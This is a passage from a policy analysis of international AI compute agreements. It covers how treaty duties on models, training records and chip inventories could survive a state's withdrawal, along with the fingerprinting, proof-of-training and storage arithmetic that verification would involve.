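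All these limits depend on knowing which models they cover. Suppose the imaginary state that left on 1 July 2030 had trained a model called Heron in 2029, with approval, using 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The clause covers Heron "and models derived from it". After leaving, the state starts to modify Heron.

Verifiers need a measure of how closely two models resemble each other. They could not rely on a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, because any change to the weights produces a different code. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) describes a measure that works on models of different sizes and designs. It calculates quantities from each layer's weights that stay the same when someone reorders the model's neurons or rotates its internal coordinates, changes that disguise the file without affecting the model's answers. It then expresses those quantities in terms of the word fragments that both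 models recognise, and measures the angle between the two sets of layers. The resulting distance is 0 for a copy and about 1.57, a right angle in radians, for unrelated models.

| What the state does | Typical distance, from Ritch | Does "derived from Heron" cover the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses Heron to 4-bit numbers | 0.26 | Yes |
| Fine-tunes it | 0.14 | Yes |
| Merges it with another model | 0.15 | Depends on the share |
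| Trains it much further | 1.44 | Yes, but the weights may not prove it |
| Trains another model on its outputs | 1.57 | Only if the clause says so |
| Retrains from scratch on the same data | 1.55 | No |

The distances come from open models, most of them small. The figure for training on outputs rests on only four pairs.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model, usually on a small amount of specialised data. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a usable definition of a "covered model derivative". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the term included copies of a covered model that were unmodified, combined with other software, or fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning with more than that produced a new covered model, so extra training never took a model outside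 the bill's scope.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a different cutoff, under which fine-tuning would count towards a compute threshold once it reached 15 per cent of the original training compute. They start from the smallest reduction in a model's prediction error that can be distinguished from random variation, about 2 per cent. Under a published scaling law, error falls with the 0.15 power of compute, so a 2 per cent reduction takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4 per cent.

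This figure should not be borrowed as the point where Heron becomes a new, unrestricted model, because the state could then escape the clause by training more. Fifteen per cent of Heron's compute is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about eight hours on 10,000 H100s. Smaller amounts can matter too. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a technique that greatly improved some results using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

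**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, usually as a weighted average. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the merged model's fingerprint is then the same weighted average of its parents' fingerprints, so verifiers can solve for the shares. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared a merged model with its three sources, and most of the methods it tried still matched the model to each source. Some merging methods leave a fainter trace, with distances of about 0.8 on Ritch's measure. If the clause covered only models that were at least 30 per cent Heron, the state would aim for 29 per cent to avoid it. Covering any share above the margin of error would leave less room to do this.

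The weight tests do not detect **distillation**, which is training a second model on the first one's outputs. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, classify a distilled model that started from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, even if it imitates the teacher perfectly. A state could therefore move many of Heron's abilities into a model that a clause about weights does not cover. Distillation would also save compute, since Pistillo and Villalobos report distilled models up to about ten times smaller than their teachers.

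A model's behaviour gives better evidence of which model it was distilled from. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled small "student" models from three known teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates. Checking how well a student predicted a candidate's outputs often failed, because some outputs are easy for any model to predict. The researchers then measured how much better the student predicted those outputs than an earlier version of itself. This identified the right teacher for all 19 students they kept.

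Verifiers would need a suitable earlier version of the suspect model, which a secretive state would not supply. If the state had started from a public model, they could use that. The method also assumes a single teacher, so a state could try to evade it by mixing Heron's outputs with those of several other models. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) avoids the need for an earlier version by training sample models with and without the suspected teacher's outputs and comparing the suspect with both groups. The test detected every distilled model at a 2 per cent significance level, but it was tried on only one teacher.

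A clause on Heron's outputs should cover a model only if its developer generated those outputs in order to train it. Covering every model with traces of Heron's outputs would be too broad. If Heron had served the public, its answers would be all over the web, and a foreign company could have trained on them without knowing. To establish a breach under the narrower clause, verifiers would have to prove the developer's purpose, which would usually require logs or a witness.

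Retraining from scratch on the same data leaves even less evidence linking the new model to the original. Ritch compared two training runs of a small model, Pythia-410M, on nearly identical data. The models were the same at the start, 0.38 apart after 512 steps and 1.55 apart at the end. A clause covering the retrained model would in effect restrict data and methods, including what the state's engineers remember, and would bring back much of the compute limit from which the state had just withdrawn.

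If the limits leave out retraining, however, a state with 10,000 H100s could replace Heron with an unrestricted equivalent in about 56 hours and then publish it, put it to military use or train it further. With 16 H100s, the same run would take about four years. Limits on covered models therefore mainly constrain states that have few chips when they leave. They suit the draft by Scher and colleagues, in which a leaving state gives up its large clusters and its models may be the most valuable thing it keeps.

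### How well the tests would work against a former member

The weight tests already work well on models with documented histories. Ritch's measure missed only one of 83 parent-child pairs while flagging at most 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. In the pair it missed, the developer had cut the parent down to a much smaller model and then distilled into it. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another costs only about $30 in computing.

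Heron's descendants would be harder to identify if a government tried to hide them. Ritch did not test the measure against attempts to defeat it. Thakur and Khoury did test disguises that rearrange a model's weights without changing what it does. These disguises made simpler comparisons less reliable or caused them to fail, but did not change Thakur and Khoury's own score. However, their controlled language-model tests used models of about 30 million parameters, and their method can compare only models with the same number and width of layers.

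Shared ancestry can also produce a false accusation. If the state had built Heron from a public model and later built a second model from the same one, the two would resemble each other even though neither came from the other. Neither Ritch's measure nor Thakur and Khoury's shows which model was derived from which, a problem that *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses. Verifiers can reduce the risk of a false accusation by also keeping fingerprints of the public models. Ritch found eight models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, whose makers had listed or implied the wrong version of a Qwen model as the parent. Their measured distance was 0.287 from that version and less than 0.005 from another.

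After a state withdraws, verifiers may have no access to a model's weights, but they can still query the model if the state offers it to the public. *Stemma* (2026) compares the choices that two models make among a limited set of answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect model's predictions follow the order in which the original was trained on its data. This works because a model retains data from late in its training slightly better than earlier data. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, a match as strong as the one observed would occur by chance less than once in 100 million times. A model trained separately on nearly the same data showed almost no match, so the test can distinguish a copy from a retrained model.

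The test still worked after developers had continued training for a long time, when comparing weights becomes less reliable. Three of the models that best evaded it became markedly worse at predicting text in the process. But verifiers need the order of the training data to run the test, and a state leaving the agreement will not provide it unless a separate duty to keep training records requires it to.

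### Weights that are already public

If the state published Heron's weights in 2029, no clause can undo the release. People in other countries will have downloaded the model, modified it and shared the results under other names. Pistillo and Villalobos report that by the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Bin Adil and Aamir report that more than 60 per cent of the models on the site have no parent model listed. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent the use of published weights, so their draft limits further training instead.

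A survival clause should make the same concession. If it banned the former member from using Heron, that state might be the only one barred from using a model that anyone can download. A cap on further training is easier to defend because the remaining members are also subject to one.

An exemption for published weights would let a state escape the limits by publishing all its models before leaving. The agreement could forbid publication from the day a state gives notice. This rule would not have to survive withdrawal, because the state is still a full member during the notice period. However, a government could still publish the day before giving notice. Preventing that would mean requiring members to get approval at all times before publishing any model above a certain size, a much bigger restriction that would also apply to members that never intend to leave.

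A state could arrange for its own model to leak and then claim the exemption as a victim of theft. Verifiers would struggle to tell a staged leak from a real theft, so the clause should exempt only weights that were public before the state gave notice of withdrawal, however they became public.

### The training run that stops before exit

Suppose the state is still training Heron when its membership ends. On 30 June 2030 it stops the run after 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 95 per cent of the total, and saves the partly trained model. On 1 July it is free to continue, and 10,000 H100s complete the run in under three hours. If the clause covers models that the state "trained while a member", its lawyers can argue that Heron is exempt because its training was not complete until July.

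One remedy is to restrict a model if more than a set share, s, of its training compute was used before withdrawal. The state can dilute that share by training for longer. If it used C FLOP as a member, it needs a further C(1 − s)/s to escape the clause. With a limit of 50 per cent, that is another 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 53 hours on 10,000 H100s. With a limit of 10 per cent, it is nine times as much, or about 20 days. A model that escapes the clause received at most a share s of its compute during membership. At 10 per cent, the state has therefore saved at most a tenth of the compute needed to start again, which seems tolerable.

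The calculation has to include every stage of training, or the state will call the last stage a separate project. The wording of the European Union's AI Act is suitable because it counts the compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data together. Even a complete count can understate what membership contributed. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that growing a small trained model into a larger one saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute, so the small model contributes more than its share of the total compute.

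Drafters could instead treat a model as new once it can do things that Heron could not. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers improved performance a good proxy for some risks, but notes that a regulator can assess it only by evaluating the model after it has been modified. A former member would therefore have to hand over its newest model to prove that the clause did not apply to it. A test based on compute share is cruder but would require less from the former member.

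A list drawn up on the day of exit would settle most disputes about unfinished runs. Verifiers would take a fingerprint of the latest saved version of every training run that had passed 10^22 FLOP. The clause would cover each listed version and its descendants until training done during membership made up less than 10 per cent of a model's total. By then the model would have had more than ten times as much training as the listed version, and its weights might no longer show the connection.

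The members can also prevent some of these runs from starting. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse to approve a run, so either group could reject one that would end after the exit date. In a 2007 paper on nuclear programmes, the European Union suggested more broadly that preparing to withdraw in order to pursue a military programme would violate the treaty's objectives. An AI agreement could make it a breach to prepare a run for completion after exit. The state would commit that breach while still a member, so it would remain liable after leaving even without a survival clause, but the other members would have to prove its intent.

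### The objection that the model belongs to the state

A government that withdraws will say that its own engineers built its models on its own soil, and that no treaty should control its property after it has left. The usual reply is that it consented when it joined. That reply is more convincing for a model trained during membership, when the state knew the terms and could have decided not to train it, than for one finished before the agreement existed.

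Nuclear practice partly supports both sides. Under Resolution 1887, a supplier should be able to reclaim both what it sold and any plutonium or enriched uranium made with it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*. By analogy, a country that trained Heron on imported chips would have a weaker claim to it than one that used chips it made itself. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, so few countries would have the stronger claim.

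In many countries the model would belong to a company. The government would have to keep enforcing a restriction on that company after losing its own interest in the agreement, and might have to compensate the company. Scher and colleagues, discussing AI chips, note that the American constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. A company ordered to delete a model that was very expensive to train would surely go to court.

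Finke ranks preserving sovereignty second, ahead of verifiability, among the qualities that members would want in the conditions for relaxing an AI agreement. Where members have no technical means of switching off each other's chips, Finke expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations. That favours limits whose breach would be public. Everyone would see if a government published Heron in defiance of the clause, but a government that quietly fine-tuned it for its army would probably face no consequences.

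Consent would be easier to establish if the members obtained it again for each model. The inspectors' written approval for Heron could list the limits that would continue after withdrawal, and the developer could sign it before spending anything on the training run. This would also answer a lawyer who argued after withdrawal that the approval's conditions had ended with the treaty.

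## Keeping training records and compute logs

Some of the tests that could trace Heron's descendants require information that only its developer has, such as the order of the training data. A survival clause could require a withdrawing state to keep that information, along with records of what its chips did while it was a member. This duty would not restrict what the state does next. The state would mainly need disk space, and it would deal with verifiers only when they asked for a file.

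Most of the detailed proposals for AI agreements already call for some of these records. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on compute use. Four include cryptographic proof of training, and three would have verifiers re-run declared work.

### Which records to keep

| Record | Contents | What verifiers could learn from it in 2033 |
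|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Type, serial number and site of each declared chip | Whether a chip found elsewhere came from a declared site |
| Workload log | Which job each chip ran, and when | Whether the chips had time for an undeclared training run |
| Training code and settings | The program, the model's design and the random seeds | How to repeat part of the run, and how much compute it needed |
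| Data fingerprints | A hash of each item of training data, in order | Whether the developer trained on a particular document |
| Saved versions (checkpoints) | The state of the model at intervals during training | Whether the run happened as the developer declared |

Workload logs matter most for a compute limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method it calls compute accounting, in which a data centre registers what its chips did, verifiers check the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. In a year, 10,000 H100s provide 87.6 million chip-hours, and a 10^24 FLOP run needs about 694,000 of them, or 0.8 per cent. To rule out one forbidden run of that size, the logs would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the year's chip-hours.

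Checkpoints are useful only if they are complete. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a checkpoint must contain for a verifier to resume training from it: the model's weights, the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, an honest run can take a different path when verifiers repeat it.

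### Fixing a record without revealing it

A state will not hand its rivals the training data and weights of its best models. It can instead deposit hashes of the files while it is a member and produce the files themselves only if verifiers ask. For Heron, this would work as follows:

1. Each time the developer saves a version of Heron, it adds a long random number to the file and calculates a hash, which is 32 bytes long however large the file is. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash.
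2. The developer hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and its final hash depends on every file below it.
3. The state deposits the final hash with the verifiers, who sign and date it.
4. Later, perhaps years after the state has left, the verifiers choose a file and ask for it.
5. The state produces the file, its random number and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the final one. With 400 files, that takes nine hashes. If the result matches the deposit, the file has not changed since the deposit date.

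The verifiers must wait until after the deposit to choose which records to examine. In *OVIG* (2026), a similar tree stops a trainer from altering checkpoints once it knows which ones an auditor will examine. *SciCheck* (2026) makes the choice using random numbers generated after the deposit, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

A matching hash shows that a file is old but, as Xia and colleagues point out, sealing a record does not make it truthful. A state could invent a workload log and then deposit its hash. Verifiers therefore need to repeat some of the computation or compare the log with evidence that the state did not write.

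Cankaya proposes collecting such evidence with taps on the data centre's network cables in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The verifiers receive signed hashes of the traffic, while the operator stores the readable version and must later open random parts of it in a secure facility. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar idea to the link between a data centre and the outside world. If a log shows 10,000 chips answering users' questions all weekend, but almost no traffic crossed that link, the log is probably false.

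### From training transcripts to exact replay

The idea of keeping such records for AI treaties goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that developers keep a training transcript consisting of a run's settings, its data in order and its checkpoints. At random moments, software built into each chip would store a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. If inspectors later found that hash, the developer would have to provide the transcript of a training run that produced it. The developer would open the files only on a cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection. Verifiers would re-run a few stretches of training there and check that each ended close to the next checkpoint.

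Shavit left open how to recognise a forged transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that problem through "proof of training data", meaning any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model.

One of their tools ties the run's random choices to its data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, hashes the results together with a short number of its own choosing, and uses the output as a seed that sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item changes the whole order, so a developer cannot easily find a different dataset that would explain the same model. In a related forgery, a trainer chooses convenient data for each batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) addresses this by drawing the batches with publicly verifiable random numbers.

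Their other tool relies on the fact that a model predicts data unusually well just after training on it and then gradually forgets. If L is the model's prediction error, then the degree to which a model with weights W has memorised an item d is

M(d, W) = (average L on data held back from training) − L(d, W).

On average, M is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 124 million parameters. By sampling 1 per cent of the data, they could detect fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones. They estimate that their new tests add about 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original run.

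The memorisation test cannot detect data that a developer secretly added, because verifiers do not know what to test for. Re-running the stretch of training that used the data would reveal it, but verifiers could easily miss a modest amount added in a few places. This matters more for a ban on dangerous training data than for a compute limit, since a few hidden documents add almost nothing to the FLOP count.

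In 2023, re-running training could give only an approximate match, because different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the order slightly changes the rounding. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that forces every machine to use the same order. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or a standard processor and should get exactly the same bits. This removes the margin of error that a forger could exploit, but it slows training somewhat.

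Verifiers may need to check a training record in 2033, by which time the chips that produced it could have worn out. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary processor to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplications of three Nvidia chip designs, which make up most of the work in training. Replaying a large run this way would be slow, but verifiers could replay a small piece to settle a dispute after the original chips were scrapped.

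*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that is better at detecting secret additions. It records a compact summary of the model at every update in a signed chain and re-runs about 1 per cent of the updates. The system reliably detected additions that the method of Choi and colleagues missed, and it slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 per cent. But in practice it depends on disguised software that runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge what this software does. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but it is much less reasonable when the trainer is a government with an intelligence service.

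Small violations are also hard to find by checking only a sample of training steps. Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random checks in a 200-step run have a 5 per cent chance of catching a single false step, and a 41 per cent chance of catching at least one if there are ten. For fine-tuning, they tried concentrating checks on steps with unusual reported values. Compared with random checking, this cut audit time by 49 per cent in one test and 67 per cent in another when the cheater had changed the learning rate. The audit took 38 per cent longer than random checking when the cheater had skipped updates without leaving unusual values.

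Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, is harder to cover. The data do not exist until the model produces them, so the developer cannot fix their order in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to it, and Baker and colleagues note that one of the main defences against forgery has the same limit. They also describe a cheat in which the "training" code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. A treaty could still require developers to save the model's attempts and deposit their hashes as training proceeds. Verifiers could then repeat the updates, though they could not rule out that the developer had steered the attempts.

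Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to open the files, because they can prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove each step of training, and treats their expense as the main obstacle. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They estimate that it would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and expect a working prototype to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights at a time, as many leading models do. A clause written now should rely on saved files, but the deposited hashes could use a format that such a proof system could read later.

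### How much storage one run needs

Suppose Heron has 80 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment), so a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP processes about 1.7 trillion tokens. On 10,000 H100s the run lasts about 56 hours, and the developer saves a complete checkpoint 400 times, or roughly every eight minutes.

A complete checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight used in training, four for a more precise copy, and eight for the optimiser's two running averages. Heron's records then add up as follows:

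| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 400 × 80 billion × 14 bytes | 448 terabytes |
| Training data | 1.7 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 7 terabytes |
| Workload log | 10,000 chips, one 100-byte entry a minute | 3.4 gigabytes |
| Hashes of the checkpoints | 400 × 32 bytes | 13 kilobytes |

At $50 a terabyte, storing two copies of everything would cost about $45,000. Renting the chips for the run at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.1 million, so storage adds roughly 4 per cent, not counting the cost of running the disks. The share falls for larger models, because storage grows with the number of parameters, while compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. For a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate cost $60 million to $120 million, storing two copies of 400 checkpoints would cost about $230,000.

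Re-running one of Heron's 400 intervals would take 128 H100s about 11 hours. If the state had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, replaying 20 at random would give a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified interval. Raising that to 95 per cent would take about 55 replays, which would use 14 per cent as much compute as the original run. More frequent checkpoints reduce the compute needed for each replay but take more storage. Donaghy and colleagues kept one every 100 steps, which is easy for a small model.

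The two obvious ways to save space both have drawbacks for a treaty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the weights from only the most recent steps, which suits challenges during training but not questions asked years later. *SciCheck* draws a random sample of segments at the end of each pass through the data and deletes the others. Large language models are often trained on only about one pass, so verifiers would have to draw the sample more often, perhaps daily. Keeping 20 of Heron's 400 intervals would need about 45 terabytes. But if a defector later named a particular hour of the run, the checkpoints for that hour would probably be gone.

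### Who should hold the records

The verifiers should hold the hashes wherever the files are kept, because hashes are tiny and reveal almost nothing. The files could stay with the leaving state, as Shavit and Cankaya propose. This is the cheapest option and keeps the state's secrets under its control, but it also lets the state delete the files, and after withdrawal there may be nobody on site to notice.

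A neutral depositary, such as an international organisation or a third country, could hold copies that the state cannot delete. The depositary would then have the weights and training methods of many countries' best models, and foreign intelligence services would surely try to steal them. Governments might trust it with chip inventories and workload logs, but probably not with checkpoints.

As a compromise, the state could give the depositary an encrypted archive and split the key with the verifiers. Neither side could open the archive alone, but the state could block access by withholding its part. Drafters can avoid this by splitting the key into three parts, any two of which can open the archive, and giving the third to the depositary. If the state refused to cooperate, the depositary would give its part to the verifiers once a tribunal had approved their request.

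A state could still deposit an encrypted archive of nonsense. To detect this, verifiers and the state should open a few random files together while the state is still a member, and check that they match the hashes. Anyone who steals the archive could read it if the encryption is later broken, which is another reason to leave weights out of it. A sensible arrangement might put inventories, logs and training settings in the split archive and leave checkpoints with the state, in two separate buildings.

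Verifiers would also need somewhere to examine the files. A small cluster in a neutral country could replay Heron's intervals and output only whether they matched. Both sides would have to trust its software. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic of how parties could inspect such code together. Code that both sides have read can disclose less than a human inspector, because an inspector remembers everything they see on the screen.

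### The EU AI Act as a benchmark

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market, and its automatic logs for at least six months. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) says the records must cover model versions, the history of datasets, and policies on keeping or deleting data.

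An AI agreement could not copy these periods unchanged. The ten years begin when a product goes on the market, so they would never begin for a model that a government trained for its own use. The six-month minimum applies to logs of a system in operation. If an agreement applied it to workload logs, a state that finished training Heron in June 2029 could delete the logs by the end of that year, six months before it withdrew. Both periods should run from the date of withdrawal. The ten-year rule is still a useful precedent, because developers that sell high-risk systems in Europe would find it hard to call a similar duty unreasonable.

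Privacy law may conflict with a duty to keep training records by requiring a developer to delete personal data from its training set. If the developer keeps the hash of the deleted item, verifiers can still use the Merkle tree to check all the other items. But they could no longer exactly repeat the training step that used the deleted item. The developer should have to record the deletion when it happens.

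### What the records can show after exit

Suppose a defector says in 2032 that the state secretly trained a forbidden model on declared chips in March 2029. Verifiers can ask for the workload logs for that month, compare them with the network hashes and re-run some of the jobs. If the jobs do not account for the chips' time, the other members have strong evidence of a breach for which the state is still liable. If the logs, hashes and re-run jobs all match, the accusation looks weak. A government that expects false accusations after leaving therefore has its own reason to keep the logs.

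The logs in this example end on 30 June 2030, so they don't cover a run that begins the next day. Extending them would amount to continued monitoring, which requires the access that an inspection clause provides. The logs also don't cover chips that the state never declared. Heron's data and checkpoints could help show that a model discovered in 2032 descends from it, but someone has to find that model first.

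### When records go missing

Shavit compares verification to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. That inference is reasonable if a state refuses to open anything or wipes its whole archive, but weaker if the problem is with a single file. Cankaya points out that a hash may fail to match because of cheating, faulty software or one damaged bit. He recommends that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly wide disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

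The pattern of losses can help with that finding. Suppose a state says that disk failures destroyed four of Heron's 400 checkpoints, and verifiers then ask for 20 at random. The chance that their sample includes three or more of the four missing files is about one in 2,400. If it does, either many more files are missing or someone deleted those files after seeing the request. Keeping two copies in separate buildings makes accidental loss even less believable.

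Drafters can also write the inference into the treaty. A rule on missing logs could put the burden of proof on the state, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does for broken chips. Every chip-hour without a log would count as an hour of training unless the state proved otherwise, so three missing days at a site with 10,000 H100s would count as a run of slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. The rule would remove the advantage of destroying evidence, since the state would face the same consequences as if the logs had shown a forbidden run. It should apply only to records the state had a clear duty to keep, and the state should be able to offer other evidence, such as electricity bills.

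Such a rule works best against a government that wants to appear honest. Shavit and Cankaya both assume a cheater that breaks the rules only if it can avoid detection. A state that has openly left in order to build a forbidden model may care less about appearances, and might accept the blame for a wiped archive if the files would reveal something worse. To find out early whether files have been destroyed, verifiers could ask for five random files every year after withdrawal. If the state refused, the other members would learn that the evidence might be gone while witnesses still remembered the run and the depositary still had its copy of the logs.

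## How long the duties should last

The draft inspection clause binds a leaving state for three years, but that figure is only an illustration. Each duty should last as long as the thing it covers still matters, and that period differs for chips, models and records. A list of chips goes out of date as the state acquires others. Limits on a model serve little purpose once anyone can train an equally capable one. A workload log from 2029 will be just as good a record in 2039. Fairly simple arithmetic gives a starting point for each period.

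### How quickly the chip inventory goes out of date

Suppose the closing inventory lists every AI chip a state owns when it leaves. The state's total computing capacity then multiplies by k each year, and a share s of the listed chips still works after t years. At that point the listed chips provide this share of the total:

s / k^t

If a state's computing capacity doubles each year (k = 2) and 90 per cent of the listed chips survive for three years (s = 0.9), the surviving chips will then make up 0.9 ÷ 8, or about 11 per cent, of the capacity the state could use for training. Inspectors who found all of these chips in place would still not see the other 89 per cent.

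The world's capacity has grown faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and a separate Epoch AI analysis found that it tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the latest year's growth at 2.6-fold. This slowdown is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for new chips, which show that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that pace, total capacity should eventually grow at about the same rate.

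The table shows the share that listed chips would provide at several growth rates, with s kept at 0.9 throughout:

| Yearly growth in capacity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the share falls below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.1 | 82% | 74% | 68% | Longer than the chips last |
| k = 2 | 45% | 23% | 11% | 3.2 years |
| k = 2.6 | 35% | 13% | 5% | 2.3 years |
| k = 3.3 | 27% | 8% | 3% | 1.8 years |

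The last column comes from t = ln(s/q) / ln k, where ln is the natural logarithm and q is the share below which inspections no longer seem worthwhile. Setting q at 10 per cent is a judgement, but t is not very sensitive to it. At k = 2, lowering q to 5 per cent adds one year.

The growth rate matters much more, and a leaving state's rate could be far from the world average. If members refused to sell chips to outsiders, a state that has always imported them would barely add to its stock (k close to 1), and its inventory would stay accurate for as long as the hardware worked. A state with its own factories could keep adding chips, and after two or three years its inventory would cover only a small share of them. The three-year period suits a state with its own factories reasonably well but is much too short for an importer.

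Individual sites fall behind even faster than national totals. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if a state owned the largest data centre on the day it left the agreement and never expanded it, the site would have about 30 per cent of the capacity of the new largest one after a year and 3 per cent after three years.

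The buildings last much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft planned to extend the accounting life of its data centre buildings from 15 to 25 years. The draft clause gives inspectors access to listed buildings and to any new chips the state installs in them. Inspectors will therefore see more than the formula suggests if the state refills its old halls, but a state that wants secrecy will put its new chips elsewhere.

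### The accounting, physical and competitive life of a chip

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts run from three years to nine, largely because people are measuring different things.

A chip's accounting life is the period over which its owner spreads the cost. In an example from *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses over four years, or $5,000 a year over eight. Meta lengthened the accounting life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five that same month, citing the faster pace of technology in a filing quoted in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025).

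Investors disagree about whether companies set these periods honestly. Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market, estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Fortune (2026) reports the argument that AI hardware becomes obsolete when its revenue no longer covers the cost of buying, running and financing it, which happens much sooner than the accounts imply.

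Drafters can mostly ignore the dispute over when chips stop being profitable. A government that withdraws in order to train a forbidden model will run old chips at a loss, so the date they stop making money is a poor guide to when inspectors can stop counting them.

A chip's physical life is more useful because it sets the longest period for which inspecting the chip could make sense. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) reports that Google's cloud service shut down its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch. Microsoft's cloud service had retired the V100 eight years after launch, and both companies had dropped the K80 after about seven, in each case for reasons other than chip failure.

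Published failure data also suggest that AI chips last a long time. Staff at the Delta cluster, the American supercomputer that Avellar and Grunewald use for their failure rate, replaced 0.36 per cent of its A100s and 0.82 per cent of its H100s a year. These rates are far below the much-repeated figure of 9 per cent a year, which comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips and faulty memory stopped that run 220 times in 54 days. As Zeoli explains, Meta was counting interruptions rather than replacements, and a restart clears most memory errors.

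The H100 failure rate is based on only two failed cards in 146 days, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. But even at 3 per cent a year, 91 per cent of the chips would survive for three years. The value s = 0.9 is therefore cautious if breakdowns are the only cause of loss, and it leaves some room for chips that the state chooses to scrap. Raising s to 0.98 would increase the three-year share at k = 2 only from 11 to 12 per cent.

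A chip's competitive life is how long it still matters compared with everything else its owner or its rivals can use. The table above shows that this is two or three years for a state that keeps acquiring chips. If a state cannot replace its chips, their competitive life relative to its own stock is the same as their physical life, perhaps seven to nine years.

### When anyone could match a covered model

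Limits on a model lose most of their purpose when developers can lawfully train an equally capable one without asking permission. Let R be the compute used to train the covered model, divided by the compute threshold. If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for the same capability by a factor g each year, then after t years an equal model needs R / g^t times the threshold. This falls to 1 after

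t = ln R / ln g years.

The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, lets anyone train freely below 10^22 FLOP and sets an upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. A model trained at the upper limit uses 100 times as much compute as the lower threshold, so R = 100. Unrestricted developers could not train an equivalent model for 4.2 years if g = 3, or for 2 years if g = 10.

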